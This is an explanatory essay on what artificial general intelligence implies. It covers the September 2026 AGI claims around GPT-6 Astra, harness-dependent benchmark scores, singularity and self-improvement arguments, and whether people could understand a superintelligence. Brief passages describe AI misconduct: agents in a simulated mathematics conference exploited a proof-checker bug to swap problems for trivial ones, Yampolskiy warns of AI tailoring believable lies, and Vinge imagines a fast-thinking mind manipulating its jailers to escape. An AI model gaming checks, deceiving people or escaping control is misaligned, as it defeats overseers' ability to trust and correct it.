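# What artificial general intelligence does and does not imply: superintelligence, the singularity, full automation and specialised tools

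## The three expectations and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle, or learn to handle, a very wide range of cognitive tasks at roughly human level. A specialised system, by contrast, is built for one kind of problem, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. Many people expect AGI to lead to a runaway superintelligence that nobody can understand, to automate all human work, and to outperform every specialised system at its own task. Researchers disagree about all three expectations, and the founders of AGI research as a field disagree with one another.

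### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as proof that the word had become a marketing term. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman had described AGI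 as "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, writing a few days later that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's headline was *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. According to the Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the launch.

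Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society, a research association that grew out of the field's early conferences, complained about this on 10 September and then tried to supply what was missing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. These tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do the jobs that people do for a living. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and would take success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

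Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model must carry out a workflow of many steps. Nobody had directly tested it on several of the other proposed dimensions, and the society's only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had formalised and verified the result. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so the choice of test already assumes a definition.

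The most quoted figure of that month shows how much a score can depend on such choices. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that a model has never seen. The model gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

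The gap comes from the harness, the software that carries the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to carry forward. The other harness, the "provider adapter", preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories to fit. This continuity mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning was set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at the maximum setting. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, one of those outlets, admitted this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already described the effect for Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our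 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory its maker designed for it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games there too, but Astra did not. ARC Prize would not have called a model AGI even if it had solved them, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the world. It said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

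### What the words mean

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. Automating both work and war was therefore part of the idea from the start. Hardly anyone adopted the phrase at the time.

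The term reappeared separately a few years later, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it to his former colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel was putting together a book on general-purpose thinking machines at a time when most of the field had retreated to narrower problems. He and Cassio Pennachin began compiling the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2001 and published it in 2006, the year of the first AGI workshop, according to Wang (2007), an online introduction to the field that has the same title and is still updated. Its author, Pei Wang, helped organise the new community. He writes that for many of its members, AGI was simply the original "AI", with a "G" added to set it apart from work on single problems.

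The "G" in AGI has never had a single meaning. Critics took it to mean that a machine could solve every problem, an interpretation that Wang calls naive and that no AGI researcher had proposed. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant the *potential* to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Others mean the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve, or every problem that any computer can. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and performance that people find surprising. It argues that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus.

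For years the vagueness of the term AGI did little harm. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud, which people can point at from far away without knowing its exact shape. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, systems would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI has become superhuman at some things while remaining poor at others, so systems may meet one definition years before another. Today's systems are inside the cloud, and two people talking about AGI may mean entirely different machines.

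The most useful fix is to separate generality, the range of tasks a system covers, from level, how well it does them. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, does this. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but, as Musser puts it in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, barely articulate. The DeepMind team graded level against people who have the relevant skill. As Todd summarises the grades in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert AGI" matches the 90th, and superintelligence beats everyone. Todd points out that the comparison with skilled people matters because employers do not hire at random. A system that is better than the average adult at tax law may still be worse than a tax lawyer.

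*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper that Legg also co-wrote, has the most explicit definitions of the two ends of the scale. It uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a single human, at the median level on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "competent AGI", though that term sets a higher bar, the median skilled person. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. The minimum comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Go-playing systems such as AlphaGo do not count, however strong they are, because they are superhuman in only one domain. Other authors set a lower bar for superintelligence,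 "far more capable than people in virtually all domains", but on any of these definitions there is a wide gap between AGI and ASI.

"Singularity" has a loose sense and a strict one, which comes from mathematics. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the one after that three, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The singularity is the two-year mark, where the curve has no finite value. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion, in 1985, of such growth in AI that improves itself. They add that friction in any finite system normally flattens the curve into an S shape long before that point.

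In the loose sense, the singularity is the point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or understand. This sense doesn't require anything to become infinite, and it is the version that reaches the public. Antena 3's *CEO-ul Nvidia, Jensen Huang, spune că „AGI a sosit” și felicită OpenAI*, a Romanian report on Huang's announcement, describes the singularity as a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves itself so quickly that people can hardly anticipate technological progress, if at all.

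### The three links

With these terms in hand, each expectation becomes an if-then claim.

*If people build AGI, it will improve itself into a superintelligence that nobody can understand.* The classic source is a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The idea that nobody could understand the result comes mostly from a 1993 essay on the coming singularity by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Soon after that, he thought, the human era would end and we would have to discard our old models of the world. Ray Kurzweil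 brought the singularity to a mass audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He dated it to 2045 and expected a happier outcome, in which people merge with their machines.

Good's argument starts with a more capable machine than the popular version does. His first machine is already better than any human at everything, so it has passed AGI as most researchers define it. Vinge also starts from intelligence greater than ours. Getting from a system at the level of one ordinary person to Good's starting point requires a further argument, for example that AI researchers could run a million copies of it, or run it much faster than a brain. Genewein and colleagues make such an argument, and they think it unlikely that AI would stop near the human level. They also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. People might not understand the resulting system even if it arrived slowly,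 and they might understand one that arrived quickly if it could explain itself.

*If people build AGI, machines will do all human work.* This expectation comes partly from how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who accepts that wording has already assumed that AGI would be better than people at most paid work, because a system that was not better would not count as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the definition reduces complex social and scientific questions to economic metrics. Toner quotes another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not directly imply anything about jobs.

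Even the charter's definition requires less than full automation, in the sense of machines that could do every human job both better and more cheaply. It covers only "most" work, and a machine can outperform a person and still cost more. If such machines existed, employers and customers might still not use them for every job. The definition also doesn't provide a way to test whether a particular system meets it. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the Astra launch materials. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* describes the omission as odd for a company announcing the AGI era.

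Company leaders also describe this prospect without referring to the charter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speaks of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Todd explains such images by arguing that a system narrower than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the labour force. Because this argument is about economics, it needs economic evidence to support it.

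*If people build AGI, it will beat every specialised system.* This expectation has no founding text. It comes from everyday usage, where AGI means one machine that makes all the others unnecessary. The Hindustan Times described AGI as a system that can carry its reasoning and knowledge across many domains, "rather than requiring a separate specialised system for each one". Such a system need not be better than the specialised system in each domain, though it is easy to assume that it would be. An AGI that played chess at the median person's level would lose to a chess engine. Even superintelligence is usually defined as outperforming people, which the best specialised machines already do, so a superintelligence need not outperform those machines. A general system might also call on the chess engine, as language models now call on other programs where they are weak. When Wang and Goertzel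 defended their young field in 2007, they had to answer the opposite expectation, among other objections, that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones.

None of the three expectations follows from defining AGI as broad competence at human level, but they could still come true. Goertzel keeps the definition separate from the forecast. He and the other pioneers treated AGI and superintelligence as different things, but fully expected the one to turn into the other because, as he told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point". Wang, who helped to found the same field, doubts that the concept of superintelligence is coherent in the form its proponents give it. It is just as easy to mistake a definition for a forecast. Under the charter's definition, AGI outperforms people at most valuable work, but a worker can't infer from this whether or when such a system will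 exist. Toner advises dropping the word and naming the particular milestone that is supposed to set off the change. For an intelligence explosion, that would be AI research without human researchers. For lasting mass unemployment, it would be AI as adaptable as people are. A system could reach either milestone without the other.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of these claims. A theorem or an economic model can show what follows from stated assumptions, and can refute a claim of necessity with a single consistent counterexample, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold. Controlled trials measure what particular systems do on particular tasks, and Astra's two scores show how much the conditions can change the result. Observation of laboratories and labour markets covers the costs, habits and rules that trials leave out, but it rarely isolates a cause and is limited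 to the systems that exist so far. Surveys and forecasts record what people believe will happen, and how far to trust them depends on how accurate the same people's earlier forecasts were.

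## Conceptual arguments that general intelligence need not be superhuman or incomprehensible

Wang doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea because he thinks its proponents measure the wrong thing. Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) made this argument in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, in reply to Braga and Logan, who considered both AGI and the singularity impossible. Wang and his co-authors agreed with them about the singularity but expected people to build AGI, by which they meant a computer with the same cognitive functions as the human mind. Such a machine would not behave exactly like a person because it would not have a human body or a human life to learn from.

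### Skill and the rate of learning

They write that the full form of the belief that AI will lead to a singularity combines three presumptions. The first is that a single number can measure a system's intelligence. The second is that AI can raise its own number, by learning or by improving itself. The third is that once the number passes the human level, people can no longer comprehend any of the future, so it all looks to them like a single point.

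Their main objection is to how intelligence is measured. They grant, for the sake of argument, that someone could devise a score, S(t), for how well a system solves problems in general at time t. But they think people who call someone intelligent usually mean that the person learns to solve problems, so a better measure is the rate at which the score rises, S′(t). A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any person, yet hardly anyone calls it intelligent. IQ tests can fit this view even though they measure what a person can already do. People start life with roughly equal abilities, so a child who scores higher than others of the same age has probably learned faster. This inference fails for computers because they can start with any score.

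The authors then sketch four types of system, naming each after the colour of its line on their chart:

- A B-type (blue) system has a fixed score. Its designers settle at the start what it can do, as with traditional software.
- A P-type (pink) system improves towards a ceiling, more and more slowly. The authors put most machine learning here.
- A G-type (green) system improves at a steady rate and has no ceiling. Many AGI projects, including their own, aim at this.
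- An R-type (red) system's score and rate of learning both grow exponentially. They do not believe that anyone can build one.

Their chart has no numbers on it, but four simple formulas reproduce its shapes.

| Type | Score S(t) | S at t = 0 | S at t = 20 | S at t = 50 | S′ at t = 0 | S′ at t = 20 | S′ at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 80(1 − e^(−t/10)) | 0 | 69.2 | 79.5 | 8 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
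| G | 10 + 2t | 10 | 50 | 110 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | e^(0.1t) | 1 | 7.4 | 148.4 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 14.8 |

At t = 20 the fixed program has the highest score but learns nothing, while the G-type system has half that score and learns fastest. At t = 50 the R-type system has the highest score and learns fastest, but the fixed program still outscores the P-type system, which has been learning all along. A ranking by skill is therefore weak evidence of which systems are learning.

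The authors rank the types from slowest to fastest learner as B, P, G, R, but in this example that order holds only from about t = 30. At the start, the P-type system learns fastest. A single reading of S′ can therefore mislead as badly as a single reading of S, and the ranking makes sense only for the long run.

The shapes of the curves also depend on the units of the test. If the examiners report the logarithm of the R-type score, e^(0.1t) becomes 0.1t, a straight line, and the supposedly impossible system turns into a G-type one. Nobody has fixed a natural unit for general problem-solving ability, so the difference between steady and exponential growth can't carry much weight by itself. (Even the R-type score stays finite at every moment, unlike a quantity in hyperbolic growth.)

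A firmer basis for the argument is the distinction between two levels of a system. The object level consists of its beliefs and skills, which it mostly acquires from experience. The meta-level consists of the built-in procedures by which it learns and reasons, and "intelligence" here refers to these procedures. In this sense, an AGI reaches human level when its meta-level resembles that of the human mind, whatever it happens to know. People's mental mechanisms are mostly innate and change little during a lifetime. Evolution did improve them, but it took many generations, and a bad change usually kills the individual.

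Runaway self-improvement would need a system that keeps redesigning its meta-level successfully. The paper finds no convincing evidence that one could exist. It argues that supporters of the singularity cite many exponential trends, but never one in which a single system raised its own capability. It also argues that programs that rewrite their own source code are not convincing evidence, since languages such as Lisp have allowed them for many years. A system could try out many designs for itself and keep the best, but that would usually take too much time and memory, and some of the trials would be dangerous.

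From this they conclude that an AGI's total skill can go far beyond a person's, but its meta-level will stay near ours. The AGI won't surpass people on every task, because its sensors, body and experience will differ. They suggest that intelligence is like a fuzzy category, to which things belong by degree, and that full membership lies not much above the human level. They also argue that because designers specify the meta-level of a G-type system, people will still understand how it works after its score exceeds theirs, so AGI will remain "understandable and predictable in principle".

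### Weak points in the argument

The most obvious problem with redefining intelligence as learning is that a high S may be what people fear, and the paper itself accepts that a G-type system's score can rise to any level. If a machine is far better than any person at persuasion or at breaking into computers, it hardly matters to its victims whether its skill counts as intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks that people will be unable to control advanced AI, writes in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that an AI need not be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Employers, too, mostly pay for what a worker can do, so the redefinition does not address the worry about automation either.

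A second difficulty is that faster hardware can raise S′, the proposed measure of intelligence, far past the human level even if the meta-level never changes. Suppose engineers move the G-type system in the table to hardware that lets it learn ten times as fast. Its score becomes 10 + 20t and its rate of learning goes from 2 to 20, with the same mechanism inside. The proposed ceiling limits the kind of mechanism but not how fast it learns.

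Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had already separated the two possibilities. A mind like ours running much faster would have "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If Wang and his co-authors are right about the ceiling, they have ruled out only the strong kind, and Vinge thought the weak kind could still be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and who, within a few years of his own time, would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

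Another premise is that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. This fits how AGI researchers of Wang's school work. In his overview of the field, Wang describes a typical AGI project as a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model of the theory in symbols or mathematics, and a program that implements the model. His own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), follows this plan. Its theory is that intelligence means adapting with insufficient knowledge and computing resources. Its model is a logic in which each statement, such as "a robin is a type of bird", has a frequency and a confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence so far that supports the statement. Confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the sum of that amount and a fixed amount of future evidence. If nine of ten observations support a statement, its frequency is 0.9,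 and if the fixed amount is one observation, its confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, so everything the system learns from experience remains open to revision. Anyone who knows these rules can understand why NARS reasons as it does.

With large neural networks, engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical weights that no one wrote and no theory predicted. Marcus Hutter devised the leading mathematical theory of ideal machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, which he wrote with Genewein and other DeepMind colleagues, concedes that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build a practical superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with practice. The paper also points out that the makers of an AI have its full algorithmic description. For a neural network, that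 description includes every weight, but it doesn't by itself explain how the network works.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty could reply that an opaque neural network is no counterexample to a claim about AGI, because they expected that the mainstream techniques of 2018, including deep learning, would not grow into AGI. That reply protects the claim by narrowing it to machines built the way they would build them. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that people can ask the model an open-ended range of things. If he is right, or if some later network matches people across the full range of tasks, its makers will have produced general intelligence without the understanding that was supposed to come first.

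Even NARS is hard to call predictable. Wang, Liu and Dougherty admit that knowing the design is not enough to predict accurately how the system will handle a task. Every task changes its memory, so it may handle the same problem differently the second time. NARS also derives new goals from the goals that people give it, and a derived goal can grow stronger than the goal it came from and suppress it. Wang and colleagues count this as a source of originality, but admit that it makes it harder to keep the system's behaviour in line with human interests. An observer who knew the system's full design and history could still predict its behaviour, but no person knows that much.

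### Why AGI might not stay at the human level

Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion from a different definition. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a test that people fail. He borrows an example from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. If a surgeon cut the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from an eye to the brain and inserted a device that shuffled their signals in a fixed but random order, even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well as before. No information would be lost, but the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Yampolskiy adds things that narrow AI could already do by 2020 and people cannot, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina.

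By his definition, people are not general intelligences, and human-level AI is not AGI. An AGI could do everything that every specialised system can do, which makes it the same thing as a superintelligence. He concludes that the dispute over how fast AI would go from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions".

That last step doesn't work, because a definition can remove the distance between AGI and superintelligence only by adding it to the distance between human-level AI and AGI. How long AI will take to cross that distance, if it ever does, is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle. Under Yampolskiy's usage, nobody has built AGI, and a system at the median human level on most tasks would not qualify. His observation that human abilities are an odd and patchy selection from all possible ones still holds, and it makes the human level an unlikely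 place for a natural ceiling.

Goertzel's remark that the human level is an arbitrary point amounts to the same claim. He also told Musser that he had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. In Vinge's terms, this is weak superhumanity. Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, wants more from an AGI than speed. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This bears directly on Wang's ceiling, because Bach also judges intelligence largely by learning, and he sees no reason why people should be the best possible learners.

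The DeepMind paper makes the most developed case against a plateau. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of intelligence on the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, weighted towards simpler ones. Intelligence on this scale is a continuum, with Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, at the top. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates their probabilities as observations come in, and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power.

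AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment and is scored on its average performance over a lifetime of interaction, so learning quickly raises its score. Wang's objection that problem-solving scores leave out learning therefore does not apply. However, the continuum does not show that higher levels of intelligence can be reached in practice. The team acknowledges that crude approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each equal step in intelligence.

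Its practical argument therefore rests on advantages that digital systems have over brains and that grow with computing power. A machine can take in several books in seconds, think faster on better chips, and have a much larger working memory than a person. Operators can also copy it with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience directly. Given these advantages, the team judges a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, "at least" for collectives of AI systems. That qualification matters because almost all of the advantages are in speed, memory or number, which again amount to weak superhumanity, on a very large scale.

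The team is less sure about single systems. One member, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from text that already contains human concepts such as force and causality, and they may be unable to form comparable concepts from raw data. The team doubts that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real, a single model could have superhuman speed and memory while its ideas stayed within the human range. The team's paper lists mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, so the barrier does not prevent discovery. Those results do not disprove the barrier, however, because a new proof can use old concepts. The team leaves the question open and notes that large groups of such models might still outperform any human organisation.

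On this first half of the dispute, the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and his co-authors accept that an AGI's skills could far exceed ours. Their opponents' best arguments are about more of the same kind of thinking, done faster and by more copies. No one knows whether there is a better kind of thinking, and neither a definition nor a chart can settle the question.

### Four senses of "understand"

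The claim that nobody could understand a superintelligence combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Understanding a system can mean knowing how it works in general, knowing why it reached one result (such as refusing a loan), or being able to predict what it will do. A person may also be able to check that an answer is right without knowing how the system found it or being able to follow the reasons for it.

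Chess engines show that people can understand how a system works and check its results without being able to predict each thing it does. An engine's programmers know that it searches through possible moves and uses a method for evaluating positions. If it is much stronger than they are, they can't predict its next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the engine. They can still predict that it will win. And if the engine reports a forced checkmate, another program can check the claim by going through every defence.

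Vinge's claim that people would have to discard their old models of history and technology is about prediction. He describes how writers of technically careful science fiction came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This does not imply that people could not follow a particular proof produced after the singularity, or learn how a particular machine works. Vinge did not treat the wall as completely opaque either, since he made predictions about a world with superhuman minds in it. He argued that competition would make the singularity very hard to prevent, and that laws strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals.

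In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls an AI unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but useless. One that gave only the two most important facts would be clear but wrong, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

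To turn the dilemma into a proof, he compares explanation with lossless compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But no lossless method can shorten every string of symbols. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so any scheme that shortened all eight would give at least two of them the same code. Some decisions therefore cannot be compressed. An AI could make only decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to reject the best one.

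The counting is correct, but it shows only that some possible strings are incompressible. It doesn't show how often a real system's decisions are. Genewein and colleagues, discussing compression for another purpose, note that few strings can be compressed, and that those few have structure a system can potentially learn. Useful AI works on data of that sort. The argument also relies on requiring explanations to be "completely accurate". Hardly any explanation that people give each other meets this standard, and Yampolskiy himself cites experiments in which people made up reasons for their actions afterwards. A refused applicant may only want to know what would have changed the decision, and a short answer to that question can be completely accurate.

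Yampolskiy also argues from the premise that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. In his example, a chess machine explains sacrificing its queen by proving that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be too long for anyone to survey, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system, so some decisions would have no explanation. The point about length is sound, but the appeal to Gödel is much weaker, because an AI working within the same formal system can't prove those statements either, and because Yampolskiy concedes that translating decisions into statements about numbers need not preserve their meaning.

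The argument that people could not understand a superintelligence rests mostly on human limits. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine could hold a trillion. Yampolskiy says that a superintelligence explaining itself to the cleverest human would be like a scientist explaining quantum physics to a small child. The child usually gets a simplification or a fib, and Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor highly believable lies to its listener's mental capacity. Yet he grants that people with infinite time would belong to the same class of computer as the superintelligence.

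In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, starts from the fact that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can imitate any other. He holds that all thinking is computation and that the brain is universal in this sense, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". Brains are limited only by speed and memory, he argues, and technology can supply both. He concludes that it is a mistake to worry that people might be to AGIs as insects are to people.

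Hardware aside, the astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be closed to us, as quantum theory is closed to a chimpanzee. David Deutsch disputes this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us past it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no such aid could overcome it, then in his view Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

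In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested the theory against differences in human ability. He said that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, they lack software, meaning knowledge, habits and interests that they could in principle acquire. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, which points to hardware. Deutsch answered that the families may have treated the twins alike in ways that nobody has measured. This may be true, but it is a guess made to protect the theory, and Patel reasonably found the hardware explanation simpler.

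The commenters on LessWrong found a more basic gap. A universal computer has unlimited memory and a brain does not, so a difference in quantity can put an idea out of reach just as a difference in kind can. Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. One commenter imagined using infinite paper and time to work out a value of an extraordinarily fast-growing function, and still having nothing to say about the result. Another accepted that a slowly augmented brain might come to understand anything, but doubted that its owner could explain it to their former self.

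Deutsch and Yampolskiy both accept that a superintelligence could produce explanations too long or too intricate for an unaided person. They differ mainly over whether aids should count. Deutsch includes what a person could understand with a computer or an extended brain, while Yampolskiy asks what people can grasp as they are now. Yampolskiy's question is the relevant one for anyone who must soon approve a machine's decision, although his theorems do not show how often people will be unable to understand such decisions.

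However, Deutsch agrees with the pessimists about prediction. He writes that an AGI's choices will be hard to predict without running it, and that nobody will be able to prove from its initial state what it will never think. He means this of any AGI, including one no cleverer than its makers, and of humans, who already deal with one another's unpredictability every day. Unpredictability therefore comes with creative thought at any level and is not a sign of superhuman intelligence.

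Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so checking is the most promising of the four when machines know more than people do. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, lets a small program confirm every step, so the reader can trust the theorem without following the argument. But somebody must still make sure that the formal statement matches the intended one, and the checker must be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents worked on increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some other agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers. Many questions, such as those about a medical policy or a peace treaty, have no checker.

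### Limits on any superintelligence

Another reason Vinge's wall is not completely opaque is that physics and mathematics constrain every possible machine, so we can know some things about a superintelligence in advance. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit.

The most basic limits on any intelligence come from physics. No signal travels faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a piece of information, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold. Experiments on living organisms or whole economies can go no faster than the processes they study, unless a sufficiently accurate simulation can replace them. Manipulating matter also takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible.

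Measurements are imprecise and observations incomplete, so even a perfect reasoner could not predict or control everything. According to computational complexity theory, some problems need more and more steps as they grow, until no realistic computer could finish them. Other limits are logical, and extra computing power can't remove them. Gödel's theorem describes one such limit. Another is the halting problem, which no program can solve because it requires deciding, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop.

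These limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine. The team acknowledges that the limits are much less help with the questions people actually ask, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Complexity limits usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. For example, a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large to search, but ordinary chess engines already play superbly using approximations. To learn what a superintelligence could not do in practice, researchers would need to know which problems are hard even to approximate, and theory offers much less guidance on that. For many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be may be to build it and run it. The team therefore expects forecasts of what ASI can do to depend mainly on extrapolating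 from the measured performance of existing systems, and warns that such extrapolations quickly become very uncertain.

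## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

Machines that think faster than people, or that outnumber them, would already be superhuman in Vinge's weak sense. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Philosophers have argued over whether this would happen, and economists have tried to work out the conditions for it with equations.

### The premise that carries the weight

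Good's argument of 1965 comes to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines can design a better one in turn, and the gains neither dwindle nor take ever longer to achieve.
5. Therefore machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

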